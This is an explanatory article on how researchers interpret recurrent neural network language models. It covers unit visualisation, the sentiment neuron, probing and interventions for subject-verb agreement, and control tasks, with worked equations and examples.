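# Explaining how recurrent neural networks process language: visualisation, probing, dynamical systems and algebra

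## Recurrent language models and what it means to explain one

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a fixed-length vector, called the hidden state, from each element to the next. In a language model, the elements are tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. Each coordinate of the hidden state is called a unit. A network with 500 units must store everything it retains about the text so far in 500 numbers, however long the text is.

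A single equation describes every network of this family:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector that stands for the token at position $t$ (the network learns one for each token in its vocabulary), $h_{t-1}$ is the old hidden state and $h_t$ the new one. The function $F$ is the update map. It is the same at every position, and $h_0$ is usually zero. A second function, the readout, turns the state into an output. In a language model it computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, $s = V h_t + c$, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

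$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

These are probabilities for the next token. To train the network on next-token prediction, its developers run it over a large body of text and compare its probabilities at every position with the token that actually follows. The penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the right token, so the penalty is 0.69 if $p$ was 0.5 and 4.6 if $p$ was 0.01. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty. The text has no labels marking nouns or open brackets. If the network learns to store whether the subject of a sentence is plural, it does so because this helped to lower the penalty, and nothing in the training favours a form of storage that a linguist would recognise.

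### Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs

The simplest update map in common use goes back to Jeffrey Elman, who described a network of this kind in 1990. In its modern form it is

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

$W$ and $U$ are weight matrices, $b$ is a weight vector, and tanh squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. Many small networks built for analysis use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, instead of tanh. $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU makes exact calculation much easier, because the update involves only multiplication and addition as long as the same units stay above zero.

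The trouble with Elman's map is that it rewrites the whole state at every token. A number stored at the first word has to survive a multiplication by $W$ and a squeeze through tanh at each word after it. The training signal travels the same road backwards, and it tends to fade or blow up on the way. Gates are the standard remedy. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each token and multiplies into another vector, coordinate by coordinate (written $\odot$). The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ keeps the numbers in range. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, has two gates:

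$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z h_{t-1} + U_z x_t + b_z)\\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r h_{t-1} + U_r x_t + b_r)\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + U x_t + b)\\
h_t &= (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The update gate $z_t$ sets how far each unit moves from its old value towards the candidate value $\tilde h_t$. A unit keeps its old value when its gate is 0 and takes the candidate value when its gate is 1. (Some papers swap $z_t$ and $1-z_t$.) The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. If every reset gate is 0, the candidate depends only on the current token.

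The long short-term memory, or LSTM, is older. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997, and the version in general use carries two vectors forward, a cell $c_t$ and an output vector $h_t$. At each token it first computes three gates and a candidate value for the cell:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)\\
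\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + U_c x_t + b_c)
\end{aligned}
$$

From these it computes the new cell and the new output vector:

$$c_t = i_t \odot \tilde c_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

The forget gate $f_t$ scales the old cell, the input gate $i_t$ scales what the network adds to it, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell passes into $h_t$, the only part that reaches the readout. A cell unit with its forget gate at 1 and its input gate at 0 keeps its value indefinitely. With the forget gate at 0.99, about 90% of the value remains after ten tokens; at 0.9, about 35% remains. The network carries the pair $(c_t, h_t)$ forward, although papers on LSTMs often call only $h_t$ the "hidden state". A study of $h_t$ alone can miss information that the cell holds while the output gate is closed.

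### Linear recurrences and the models now in use

In all three of these maps the old state passes through a nonlinear function, so the obvious way to run them is one token after another, in training as in use. A linear recurrence removes the nonlinearity:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

The matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ may depend on the current token but not on the old state. Written out for three tokens, with $h_0 = 0$, the state is

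$$h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3$$

Each token adds one term, and later tokens can only multiply that term by further matrices. Because the grouping of factors in a matrix product doesn't affect the result, a computer can process many positions at once during training.

State-space models take this form. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, $A_t$ is diagonal with entries $e^{\Delta_t a_i}$, where each $a_i$ is a learned negative number and the layer computes the positive step size $\Delta_t$ from its current input. The step size acts as a gate, since a large step erases old content and writes the new token strongly, while a step near zero leaves the state almost unchanged. Two other linear recurrences, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, use a matrix as their state and partly erase an old entry before writing a new one. A whole model of this type is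 still nonlinear, because it stacks many such layers with nonlinear functions between them, and the input to a higher layer already depends on earlier tokens.

In late 2026, recurrent layers are common in large language models, nearly always alongside attention, the mechanism used in transformers. Attention keeps a separate entry for each earlier token and looks entries up by their content. A recurrent state uses less memory because it does not keep these entries, but *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that individual past tokens are then no longer directly retrievable. Of the eleven high-performing open-weight models it compared in September, five have recurrent layers and all eleven have some form of attention. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) names Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the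 leading open-weight model on 3 December. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 93 layers for this model, 69 of which are Kimi Delta Attention.

Language models with no attention are rare. Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, counted one among 101 models, the LSTM descendant xLSTM 7B. Researchers also still train the older nonlinear designs. *ParaRNN* (2025) describes GRU-type and LSTM-type language models with 7 billion parameters whose training converged smoothly. In hybrid models, which combine recurrent and attention layers, *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the query the attention layers use to search the text comes from the linear-recurrent layers around them.

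### Two units, three tokens

A network small enough for pencil and paper shows what an update map does to a text. Take a language with two letters, *a* and *b*, and a network with two units and the map $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + x_t)$, where

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

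These weights come from no training; they just make the sums easy. Starting from zero, the text *aba* gives:

- After *a*, the state is (1, 0).
- For *b*, the product $W h_1$ is (0.5, 0.5). Adding (0, 1) gives (0.5, 1.5).
- For the second *a*, the product $W h_2$ is (−0.5, 1). Adding (1, 0) gives (0.5, 1).

ReLU changed nothing here because no sum was negative. If the readout uses the values of the two units directly as the scores for *a* and *b*, the probability that *b* comes next is $e^{1}/(e^{0.5}+e^{1})$, or 0.62. The penalty is 0.47 if the next letter is *b* and 0.97 if it is *a*.

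The same calculation for all eight texts of three letters gives these states:

| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *aaa* | 1.5 | 1 |
| *aab* | 0.5 | 2 |
| *aba* | 0.5 | 1 |
| *abb* | 0 | 2 |
| *baa* | 1 | 0.5 |
| *bab* | 0 | 1.5 |
| *bba* | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| *bbb* | 0 | 1.75 |

No two rows have the same state, so the state determines the whole text. Unit 2 is enough to recover the last letter, since it is at most 1 after an *a* and at least 1.5 after a *b*. Neither unit alone determines the first letter, and no weighted sum of the two does either. The state for *aba* lies exactly halfway between the states for *baa* and *bab*, so no straight line can separate it from both, and a linear classifier cannot recover the first letter even though the state determines it.

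### Why the state is hard to interpret

This kind of muddle already arises with two units and eight texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens, and the network must predict well after any likely one using a state of only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Training can achieve this by merging histories that lead to the same continuation and separating those that don't. Which histories are merged depends on the statistics of the training text and need not follow grammatical categories. The state also has no labelled component where a researcher could look up, for example, the third word.

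Single neurons frequently respond to several unrelated concepts, so a unit often has no single meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews why this happens. One hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of states, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another. The features then interfere with one another a little, which is less of a problem when few of them are active at once.

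Bereska and Gavves also point out that a neuron is a meaningful object only where the architecture treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Tanh and ReLU do this because they act on each coordinate separately, but a linear recurrence with unrestricted matrices does not. For any invertible matrix $P$, replacing the state $h_t$ with $P h_t$, $A_t$ with $P A_t P^{-1}$, $B_t$ with $P B_t$ and the readout matrix $V$ with $V P^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged, but each unit now holds a mixture of the original units. What unit 17 means in such a layer therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The diagonal matrices in Mamba remove most of this freedom, so its coordinates are better candidates for interpretation, though nothing guarantees that any of them represents one thing.

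### Four kinds of prediction

Researchers have studied hidden states for decades. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that Elman was tracing the path of the state through a sentence by 1991, and that many studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued what information was present inside language networks. They caution that drawing conclusions from the presence of information still requires care.

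*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It defines understanding how a network makes its decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Prediction without knowledge of mechanisms is not enough, because a second copy of a network predicts the first perfectly without explaining it. A useful explanation must be simpler than the network, and it must predict behaviour better than someone could without knowing anything about the network's internals. For example, if 90% of the subjects in a test set are singular, a method that reads the subject's number from the network's state with 90% accuracy does no better than always guessing "singular".

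"Prediction" covers several different achievements, and explanations of recurrent networks differ a good deal in which of them they deliver. Four are worth keeping apart:

1. Reading a property from the state. Given only $h_t$, a researcher says something true about the text, such as its last letter or the number of its subject. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose.
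2. Foretelling the effect of an intervention. The researcher says in advance how the output will change after someone alters the state or the weights, for instance by ablation, which sets a unit to zero.
3. Foretelling behaviour on new or longer inputs, including the mistakes that the network will make on them.
4. Foretelling accuracy, ability or the course of learning from the weights, the architecture or the task, without measuring them on sample texts.

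The two-letter network shows that a property can be readable from the state without affecting the current output. Suppose the readout gave weight to unit 1 only. A probe could still read the last letter from unit 2 without error, but setting unit 2 to zero after *aba* would not change the next prediction. The ablation could still affect later predictions, because the update map feeds unit 2 into unit 1. If another *a* follows, unit 1 becomes 1.25 instead of 0.75. Checking only the next prediction can therefore miss the effect of an intervention on a recurrent network.

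An explanation that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on some inputs can still fail on others. For example, treating the network's update as purely linear, without the ReLU, implies that adding 1 to unit 2 after the first letter lowers unit 1 by 0.5 two letters later and leaves unit 2 unchanged. This is correct for *aaa*, *aab* and *aba*, but wrong for *abb*, because the ReLU holds unit 1 at zero with or without the intervention.

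Text length causes a similar problem, even when a researcher only reads a unit's value. A threshold of 1.2 on unit 2 correctly sorts all eight three-letter texts by their last letter. But after *aaaa* the unit's value is 1.25, so the threshold wrongly gives *b* as the last letter. A researcher who had tested only the shorter texts would have had no reason to reject 1.2.

Predicting the network's behaviour from its weights takes a different kind of argument. The matrix $W$ turns the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks every distance by a factor of $\sqrt{1/2}$, about 0.71, and ReLU never moves two points further apart. Two texts that differ only in their first letter begin with states $\sqrt{2}$ apart. After twenty more letters, the states are at most $\sqrt{2} \times 2^{-10}$ apart, or 0.0014, and with the original readout the first letter can shift the next prediction by less than a tenth of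 a percentage point. We can prove this for every text of that length without running the network, but we learn nothing from this argument about what the network does with recent letters.

A rule that fully described one network's behaviour on any input would not show whether a second training run would arrive at the same rule, or how long that would take. Similarly, a theorem about an architecture can establish that no choice of weights solves a task, but a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that gradient descent will find them.

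Accuracy forecasts can also succeed without any insight into the mechanism. In November 2026, the research institute Ai2 released a family of five open hybrid models that use recurrent Gated DeltaNet in 80% of their layers. In Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, a trend line fitted to the scores of the four smaller models predicts the average score of the largest, which has 2.7 billion parameters, to within 0.3 points. Making this forecast did not require examining any hidden states. A forecast of accuracy supports an explanation only if it follows from the explanation's account of how the network works.

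## Reading single units in character-level language models

The most direct way to study a unit is to run a trained network over a passage, record the unit's value after every character, and print the passage with each character coloured by that value. The researcher then looks for a rule, for example that the unit is high inside quotation marks and low everywhere else. This method suits character-level networks because much of what they have to track, such as an open bracket, is visible on the page.

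In the widely read blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) coloured Wikipedia text by the value of a single unit, with green for high values and blue for low ones. One unit was high inside web addresses and low outside them. Another was high inside the double square brackets that mark a link in Wikipedia's source text. It switched on only after the second bracket, so Karpathy guessed that a different unit counts the brackets. He picked these examples because they looked interesting, and estimated that about 5% of units had learned something readable, but gave no criterion for "readable". He called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is large and spreads information over many units.

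### Lines, quotation marks and brackets

For *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Li trained Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs with one to three layers on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). They coloured passages by the cell values of their best LSTMs. One cell's value started high at the beginning of each line and fell slowly with every character until the next newline. Other cells had high values inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the brackets after an *if* statement, and the value of one rose with the indentation of the code.

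Karpathy and colleagues cut off the training signal after 100 characters, so training did not directly reward the quotation unit for tracking longer quotations. The unit still stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. They suppose that such units develop on short quotations and then also work on longer ones. This is plausible because some forget gates in the trained networks were above 0.9 almost all the time.

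Karpathy and colleagues tested whether the networks benefit from distant text by comparing them with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from statistics on the 20 characters before it. The best LSTM had an average penalty of 1.082 on *War and Peace*, against 1.195 for the 20-gram model, and 0.840 against 0.889 on the Linux code. Its advantage was largest on characters that depend on distant text: the newline in the novel, which comes about every 70 characters, and whitespace and brackets in the code. The LSTM was only slightly better at predicting a closing brace within 20 characters of its opening brace. Its advantage grew with distance up to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank.

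Karpathy and colleagues counted an error wherever a model gave the right character a probability below 0.5. Their best LSTM made errors on 42% of the test characters in *War and Peace*, and an LSTM with one twenty-sixth as many parameters made errors on 56%. A model with a context of at most nine characters could also have avoided 81% of the errors that the larger LSTM avoided, so the extra size mostly improved short-range prediction.

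A unit that tracks line length could plausibly explain an advantage in predicting newlines. This is a conjecture, because Karpathy and colleagues did not switch the unit off to see whether newline prediction got worse.

### Searching for similar patterns

Inspecting hundreds of units one by one is slow, and it misses information that several units hold together. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, built a tool that starts from the text instead. The user selects a stretch of words and a threshold $\ell$, and the program finds the set $S_1$ of units whose values are at least $\ell$ throughout the stretch. The user can also require that these units be below $\ell$ just before or just after it. For any other stretch in the data, from position $a$ to position $b$, the program computes the corresponding set

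$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

where $h_{t,c}$ is the value of unit $c$ at position $t$. It ranks the stretches by the number of units that $S_1$ and $S_2$ share, and breaks ties in favour of stretches with fewer additional units on. If $S_1$ is {3, 8, 21}, a stretch with exactly these units on ranks above one with {3, 8, 21, 40}, and both rank above one with {3, 8}. The user sees the best 50 matches.

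Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on an artificial language of brackets nested up to four deep. They selected the start of a fourth-level stretch and found several units that were on at that depth. They then tried it on a word-level LSTM trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, although they began with other words, and selecting the start of a verb phrase returned mostly verb phrases. Strobelt and colleagues point out that the tool can't confirm that the network distinguishes the two, so they computed $S_1$ for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus and found that the two types did separate.

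The distinction showed up in sets of units. Single readable units were rare in the text models, apart from a few for quotation marks, brackets and commas. They were easier to find in an LSTM trained on the chords of rock and pop songs, which often repeat the same progressions.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known readable unit tracks sentiment, which is more abstract than punctuation. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units to predict the next byte (in English text, usually one character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. In this LSTM variant, the current input rescales the previous output vector before it reaches the gates. Training took about a month.

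Radford and colleagues then had the network read labelled reviews, took its cell values at the end of each one, and trained a linear classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. The classifier needed surprisingly few units, and one of them followed sentiment by itself. On film reviews from the website IMDB, a threshold on this unit's value classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, while a classifier with all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Half of the test reviews are positive, so always guessing the same label would score 50%. Sentiment could therefore be read accurately from the network's state, even on texts from a different source than the training data. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit holds almost all the information about sentiment that the network retains.

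OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) includes a review coloured by the unit's value, which shifts sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous". The value also changes at the ends of sentences. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it drops after "lost" and further at the end, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment.

Radford and colleagues also intervened on the unit, holding it at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. With the unit at 1, one sample began "Best hammock ever!"; with the unit at −1, another included the sentence "A waste of time and money." The intervention did not fully control the text, since one of the negative samples opens with "Great little item." Radford and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contain more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The samples support the prediction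 that 1 makes the text positive and −1 makes it negative, but the paper gives no success rate and no comparison with other units.

### How much depends on one unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim that nearly all the sentiment information is in one unit. They trained new classifiers on all the units of the published network, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. In a further test, they added "Wonderful" to the end of every test review. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

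| Reviews | All units | Without sentiment unit | Sentiment unit only | All units, "Wonderful" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 | 52.17 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 | 57.22 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 | 77.06 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 | 91.16 |

Removing the sentiment unit lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset, so the other units together hold enough information to replace it. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit. The comparison is uneven because each classifier had 100 units to use. The sentiment unit still predicts sentiment remarkably well for a single unit, but they found other single units that rivalled it.

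This deletion took place outside the network, so the sentiment unit kept working while the network processed each review, and the update map could pass its value to other units at every step. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that the information is in one place, but it does not show whether next-character prediction depends on the unit. Testing that would require ablating the unit inside the running network.

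The last column shows a weakness of the classifier. Donnelly and Roegiest suspected that the final state depends too much on the end of a text, and one added word brought accuracy on the short Stanford reviews close to chance. One word had little effect on accuracy for the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten added words reduced it to 50.30%. A classifier that used the average of the cell values over the whole text was largely unaffected, although it was less accurate on the unaltered short reviews.

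### Why a striking picture is weak evidence

Researchers who colour text by a unit's activation usually pick the unit after seeing the colours. Suppose a passage consists of ten stretches, alternately quotation and narration, and a unit is high or low in each at random. The probability that it is high in every quotation and low in all the narration is $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand. Among 4,096 such units we should expect four perfect matches by luck, and more if the researcher would also have accepted a match with brackets or line ends. Real units don't behave like coin flips, but their values often change slowly, so even a long passage may contain few independent observations.

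The solution is to settle on a rule and then test it on new text, as Radford and colleagues did with their threshold. Researchers can also use new text to correct the rule. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes a unit that appeared to respond to horse racing until researchers made up new contexts and found that it responded to racing in general.

Even a rule that holds on new text doesn't establish that the network relies on the unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, examined this in image classifiers. They measured how selective a unit is for one class of image:

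$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activity for all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one. Morcos and colleagues ablated units and measured how much the network's penalty rose. If readable units mattered more, ablating more selective units should raise the penalty more. The correlation between selectivity and the rise in penalty was only 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network for small photographs. In the photograph network, ablating more selective units therefore tended to raise the penalty less, mainly in the early layers.

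The result may not hold for language models, because Morcos and colleagues studied no recurrent networks and did not measure selectivity for features, which would be closer to what a quotation unit shows. Ablating one unit can also mislead when other units carry the same information. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) therefore trained networks in a way that discouraged selective units. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their results demonstrate that networks do not need such units and sometimes do better without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), however, gives evidence that selectivity is important for learning in the early epochs (passes through the training data).

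Setting units to zero can also be too weak an intervention. In one experiment in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), zeroing 50 units from a ranking based on their link to Spanish grammatical gender produced an error rate of only 1%. Shifting the values of 50 units from the same ranking raised it to 49%, and most of the errors were the right word in the wrong gender. Radford and colleagues' choice to hold the sentiment unit at an extreme value was therefore sensible. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues also changed the values of individual units, which let them steer translations in predictable ways.

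### From pictures to hypotheses

Researchers have used single units to read properties of a text from the state and, for sentiment, to predict the direction of an intervention's effect. They have not used them to predict accuracy or the course of learning. Donnelly and Roegiest did predict a type of mistake on altered inputs, but it was made by the classifier they had trained, not by the language model.

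The method has mainly contributed hypotheses that other methods could test. For example, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, noticed a unit that fires at the boundaries of words and of morphemes, the meaningful parts of words. Further experiments indicated that the network extrapolates from word boundaries to morpheme boundaries. Later researchers also found units that store whether a subject is singular or plural, and traced sentiment in recurrent networks to a line attractor, a line of nearly fixed points in the state space. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that many neurons in the transformer GPT-2 small contribute to a single direction that carries sentiment. Radford and colleagues had suggested that an LSTM might instead use a single unit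 because its gates act on each coordinate separately.

Line length has been studied most thoroughly since, though in a transformer. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break lines of fixed width. A linear probe recovers the number of characters since the last newline almost perfectly, yet the average states for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a curve that winds through six dimensions rather than along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension has too little room to keep so many counts apart. The unit whose activation fell along each line in Karpathy and colleagues' LSTM may likewise have been only the most visible part of a count that many units shared.

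Gurnee and colleagues also ran the causal tests that were missing in 2015. Ablating the directions that hold the count substantially impaired the model only where the next token was a newline, and substituting the average state for a different count changed where the model broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) similarly reports that removing three directions sharply increased line-breaking errors at every width tested. Knowing the mechanism also helped Gurnee and colleagues construct inputs that make it fail. Some of the attention components that locate the previous newline also respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. As they had predicted, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the model's line breaks. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

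## How LSTM language models keep track of subject and verb number

Verb agreement is a stricter test of a language model than sentiment or line length, because grammar determines the right answer. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb must be plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. "Cabinet" is singular and nearer to the verb, so a model that matches the verb to the most recent noun will produce "is". Linguists call a noun an attractor when it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. People also make agreement errors with attractors.

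To run the test, a researcher feeds the model the words before the verb and compares its probabilities for the two verb forms. If the subject is plural, the model passes when it gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even if it gives some other word a higher probability than both. Random guessing would score 50%.

### How well the models do

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million test cases from Wikipedia. They first trained an LSTM with 50 units to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural, giving it the correct answer for each training sentence. It made errors on only 0.83% of the test cases, but most of the cases are easy because the verb often directly follows its subject. A version that was given only the common nouns of each sentence made errors on just 4.2%.

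When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full LSTM had an error rate of about 6%, compared with 46.4% for the noun-only version. With four attractors, the full LSTM's error rate was still only 17.6%. It had more trouble with relative clauses that lack the word "that", as in "the landmarks this article lists here are", and was wrong 25% of the time when such a clause contained one attractor.

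An LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained only to predict the next word did much worse. Its overall error rate was 6.78%, and its accuracy was below chance on the hardest cases. A Google language model with about a billion parameters was wrong on 28.5% of the sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction does not teach a network this kind of grammar well enough.

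Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, reached the opposite conclusion with better-tuned networks. They trained LSTMs with two layers of 650 units on about 80 million words of Wikipedia text in each of four languages. In their test sentences, at least three words separate the two words that must agree. Some sentences test agreement other than between subject and verb, such as between adjective and noun.

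A model might also get agreement right by using the meanings of words, since dogs are more likely than neighbourhoods to bark. To rule this out, Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words with random words of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column is for an LSTM that was given only five words at a time.

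| Language | Original sentences | Nonsense sentences | Nonsense, five-word window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 |

Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the original Italian sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, only two to three points above the LSTM. On English sentences from Linzen and colleagues' test set, the new LSTM came close to the network that had learned from number labels. Gulordava and colleagues credit careful tuning for this result, but they did not establish which change made the difference. They also found that networks that predicted the next word better tended to be better at agreement. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, a 2020 review, takes the results as evidence that a network can learn a substantial amount about long-distance agreement from word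 prediction alone.

These scores imply that the network retains the subject's number across several words, but they don't show where it stores the number or what goes wrong when it makes an error.

### Probing, step by step

Probing usually takes four steps:

1. Run the trained network over a set of sentences without changing its weights, and save the hidden state $h$ at a chosen word.
2. Label each saved state with the property of interest, for example $y = 1$ for a plural subject and $y = 0$ for a singular one.
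3. Train a small classifier on some of the labelled states. A linear probe computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, the probability that the subject is plural. Only $w$ and $b$ change during this training.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on states from other sentences.

The vector $w$ is a direction in the state space, so a linear probe can find a property that is spread over hundreds of units.

Probes can also help decide between hypotheses about a whole procedure. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained GRUs with 15 units to work out bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one symbol at a time. They considered two strategies. A recursive strategy works out the innermost bracket first and stores the outer results. A cumulative strategy keeps a running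 total and tracks whether the brackets so far require the next number to be added or subtracted. After the "3", the recursive strategy has the value 2 − 3 = −1, while the running total is 5 − (2 − 3) = 6.

Hupkes and colleagues calculated both values at every position and trained a linear probe to predict each from the state of their best GRU. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, more than any expression in the training data had, the correlation between prediction and target was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the recursive strategy.

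The probe's running totals changed smoothly where the true totals jump. They were also inaccurate for expressions that nest to the right, such as (9 − (4 − (3 − 1))), which the cumulative strategy should handle easily. The GRU's own answers were much worse on these expressions too, so the running total only approximately describes what the network does.

### Correcting a corrupted state

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to recover the verb's number from the states of Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM throughout a sentence. Probes on the second layer's output vector averaged 90% accuracy for sentences where the LSTM chose the right verb form and 62% for sentences where it chose the wrong one.

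They also trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at all the others. Probes trained on the words between subject and verb worked at each other's positions, but probes trained at the subject or the verb did not transfer well. The network seems to encode number one way at the subject and another way between the subject and the verb. In the sentences with wrong verbs, probe accuracy was already lower at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor appeared, and it fell below chance after the attractor.

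This suggested correcting the state at the subject. Giulianelli and colleagues ran the LSTM up to the subject, paused it, and moved its output vectors and cells a small distance in the direction that brought the probes' answers closer to the correct number. For a linear probe with the usual penalty, such a step is

$$h' = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size, which was 0.5 in the experiment. If the subject is plural and the probe gives $p = 0.3$, the state moves by $0.35\,w$. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

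Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. The English test has only 41 original sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so these gains are 3 and 18 more correct answers. The probes also remained more accurate at later words, even when applied to the gates, which the intervention had not changed directly.

The method cannot be used to improve a model on ordinary text, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance. It is useful as evidence that the network uses the directions the probes found. Comparing these shifts with shifts of the same size in random directions would make this evidence stronger.

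### What a probe's accuracy means

Without an intervention, a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information being probed. The probe may have learned to solve the task itself from simpler information, such as which word the network has just read. Or the information may be in the state but have no effect on the output, as in the two-letter network whose readout ignored one unit.

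*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes an LSTM that learned to fill in missing word endings in Basque. Even when the network predicted a wrong ending, probes could largely recover the information needed for the right one. The network may have failed to use information it had, but the probes had two hidden layers and may have computed some of it themselves.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They took the task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech and made a control version with random labels. Each word in the vocabulary gets one label at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always have label 17. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang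 define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (This has nothing to do with the selectivity of single units that Morcos and colleagues measured.)

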